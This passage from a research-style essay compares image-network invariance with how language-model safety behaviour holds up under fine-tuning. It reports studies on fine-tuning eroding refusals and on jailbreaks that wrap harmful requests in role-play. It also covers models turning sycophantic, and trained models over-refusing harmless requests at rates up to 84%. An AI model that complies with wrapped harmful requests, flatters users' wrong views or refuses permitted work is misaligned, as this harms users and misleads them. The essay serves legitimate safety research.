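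Measurement error makes the comparison harder. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores changed, often substantially, with the random seed, the number of passes through the data and randomness in generating answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions can depend on the benchmark and automated judge, and that these judges become unreliable when a damaged model writes incoherent text. Unreliable judging is most a concern for Guo and colleagues' Llama models after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, because those models' knowledge scores had fallen close to chance, while the Qwen models still scored about 50%.

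### Learned behaviour that resists later training

Learned behaviour isn't always easy to remove. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) used compression to measure how closely models still fit different kinds of text. Under further training, models tended to keep what they had learned from the huge pretraining dataset and lose what they had learned from the much smaller safety dataset. The effect grew with the size of the model and of its pretraining data. Both behaviours are learned, so we can't predict how long a behaviour will last just from knowing that it depends on the weights. The amount of data behind it seems to matter a great deal. In the image experiments, too, invariance from ImageNet pretraining largely survived fine-tuning at one location.

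Fine-tuning may also remove less safety behaviour than the compliance figures suggest. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting every response with a fixed apology, without changing any weights, reduced harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning has disrupted how it gets from recognising them to refusing them.

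This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it varies in strength. Copying the final layer's features from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the start of a response restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words outscored compliant ones. A high figure is expected here, because very little computation happens after the final layer, so copying its features nearly copies the answer. Quick relearning is better evidence, but it needs a control, since a model with no earlier safety training might also learn to refuse from a few examples.

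If the conclusion is right, it matches an earlier result for images. Kvinge and colleagues found that the last layers produce most of a classifier's learned invariance, and a new output layer can lose that invariance even if the features from earlier layers still contain all the information needed to produce it.

### Training for the same answer to altered prompts

Consistency training directly addresses the second condition, f(t(x)) = f(x). In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe it as teaching invariance to changes in the prompt, and they trace it to methods that train image networks to give matching outputs for augmented copies. They worked on sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's wrong opinion, and jailbreaks, in which it fulfils a harmful request because the user has wrapped the request in other text, such as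 a role-playing scenario.

Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training, works as follows:

1. Take a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it.
2. Record the current model's answer to the clean prompt.
3. Train the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.

The jailbreak set includes only failures of invariance, in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one. It contains 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

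The second method, activation consistency training, matches features instead of answers. Its loss is

average over positions and layers of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the features of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers only the text that the two prompts share at the end.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, are in percent. The first two columns give the jailbreak success rate on two sets of harmful requests, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

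| | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Matching answers | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Matching features | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

Matching answers stopped most jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. That estimate is rough because the test had only 105 such requests. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless requests in this training and expect that adding some would reduce these refusals. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. With either one, for example, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer about 80% of the time, up from 67.8%.

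Models can give invariant answers without having invariant features. In a sycophancy experiment with Gemma 3 4B, training on answers increased the distance between the features of clean and wrapped prompts. Image classifiers can also give invariant outputs even though the features in their earlier layers vary.

Consistency training assumes that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues point out that if it does not, the training can make it consistently unsafe. Equivariant layers can also be consistently wrong, but they guarantee consistency, whereas consistency training does not guarantee it for new wordings or after later fine-tuning, because its effect depends on the current weights.

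### Language models that ignore the order of options

Some language-model tasks have exact symmetries. The answer to a multiple-choice question should not depend on the order of the options, and the reorderings form a group. Ordinary models often change their answers when the options are reordered. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) builds the symmetry into the computation with a method called Set-Based Prompting.

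In simplified form, attention computes the new features of token i (a word or part of a word) as a weighted sum over the other tokens:

output_i = Σ_j M_ij · α_ij · W_V(x_j + p(i, j)).

x_j stands for the features of token j, and W_V is a trained matrix. The weight α_ij depends on tokens i and j and on other trained matrices. The mask M_ij is 1 if token i can attend to token j and 0 otherwise, and p(i, j) encodes their positions. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so token order can affect the result only through p and M.

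Set-Based Prompting removes information about the order of the options from both the position numbers and the attention mask. Every option starts at the same position number, so after a six-token question, the first token of each option has position 7. The mask prevents tokens in one option from using tokens in another. Swapping two options then only reorders the terms in the attention sum, which doesn't change its value. The proof holds for any trained weights.

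Suppose an answer token gives option A a weight of 1 and a value of 8, and option B a weight of 3 and a value of 4. The weighted average is (8 + 12)/4 = 5 whichever option comes first. If the position encoding doubled the weight of whichever option came second, the average would be (8 + 24)/7 ≈ 4.6 with B second and (12 + 16)/5 = 5.6 with A second.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied the method to finished models without further training. For every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy on one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, stayed within the range that reversing the options produces in the unmodified model. The options must not carry numbers or letters, because these would put the order back into the text.

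Fine-tuning can recover lost accuracy without affecting the symmetry, because the order independence comes from the attention mask and positional encoding. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained Llama-2-7b on questions in the set format. Accuracy fell with the standard loss, but a loss that rewards a clear gap between right and wrong answers raised it well above its earlier level, including on benchmarks outside the training data.

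Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, tested the symmetry after fine-tuning. Set-LLM uses similar position numbers and a related mask that also lets prompt tokens attend to later ones. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B with LoRA on four benchmarks, both in its ordinary form and as Set-LLM. They then tried the possible orders of each question's options, up to 24 per question. Worst-order accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tried.

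| Benchmark | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, worst order | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 84.1% | 76.8% | 84.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.2% | 23.7% | 57.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.3% | 69.6% | 79.9% |
| SIQA | 74.8% | 63.0% | 75.4% |

The built-in symmetry survived fine-tuning and did not reduce accuracy. As in the molecular networks, rounding still affected the answers, so Egressy and Stühmer had to run the tests in 32-bit precision to get identical answers for every input order.

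An ordinary LoRA adapter preserves the guarantee that reordering the options won't change the model's answer, although it breaks the rotational symmetry of an interatomic potential. Reordering the options moves whole tokens without mixing the numbers within a token's features, whereas a rotation does mix them. LoRA changes only how each token's features combine, and it does so in the same way for every token, so option order still has no effect. Restoring the usual attention mask or position encodings would remove the guarantee.

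### Where the analogy breaks down

No such construction is available for refusal, because rewordings of a request do not form a known group. Rewordings can be composed, but many have no inverse, since a summary or a loose translation discards details that no later rewording can reliably restore. The theorems about augmentation rely on an equally weighted average over a group, which is undefined here. A developer could average a model's answers over ten paraphrases, but starting from one of those paraphrases would produce a different ten, so the result would not be exactly invariant.

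Rewording also gives a layer no fixed matrix to commute with, because it changes the number of tokens and depends on what the sentence means. A quarter-turn acts on every image through the same matrix ρ(g), which makes E a subspace that a designer can compute. Nobody can write down the set of weights that respects meaning, so a designer can't confine a network to it.

Even a perfect invariance would be hard to specify, because safe behaviour has to vary with context. A question about how to kill a process on a computer resembles a violent request but is harmless. Training that makes refusal too uniform removes such distinctions, just as invariance to half-turns removes the difference between a 6 and a 9. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights trained only on harmful requests refused 74–84% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.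 Mixing in an equal number of such harmless requests reduced this to 30–51%, but the success rate of jailbreaks on one benchmark rose by 3 to 5 points. In the privacy experiment, too, the same conduct was acceptable in one setting and not in another.

The image experiments also have no adversary, since nobody chose Biscione and Bowers's one-location datasets to destroy invariance. Someone with access to a language model's weights, or to a fine-tuning service, may train against its safeguards on purpose, and Qi and colleagues found that this does far more damage than training on harmless data. We can learn little about such attacks from results about accidental drift. A built-in symmetry would not stop a determined attacker either, because anyone who controls the weights can usually change the architecture too.

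### Conclusions that survive

The studies of language models support some practical conclusions that do not depend on the analogy. Developers should retest a model's safety after fine-tuning, with the same benchmark and judge as before, on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Keeping safety examples in the fine-tuning data is the best-supported remedy in these studies, provided the examples cover the contexts that matter and include harmless requests. Choosing a fine-tuning task that seems close to the safety training does not reliably preserve safety.

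These results give the analogy only modest support. Catastrophic forgetting would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data erodes safety behaviour and why safety examples help, without any need for symmetry. The analogy does add a distinction between a behaviour and its consistency across wordings. Testing that distinction would require fine-tuning a consistency-trained model, such as Irpan and colleagues' version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on harmless data. If the model then refused plain requests as often as before but wrapped ones less often, fine-tuning would have removed the invariance and left the behaviour. If refusals fell equally for both, the loss would be ordinary forgetting.
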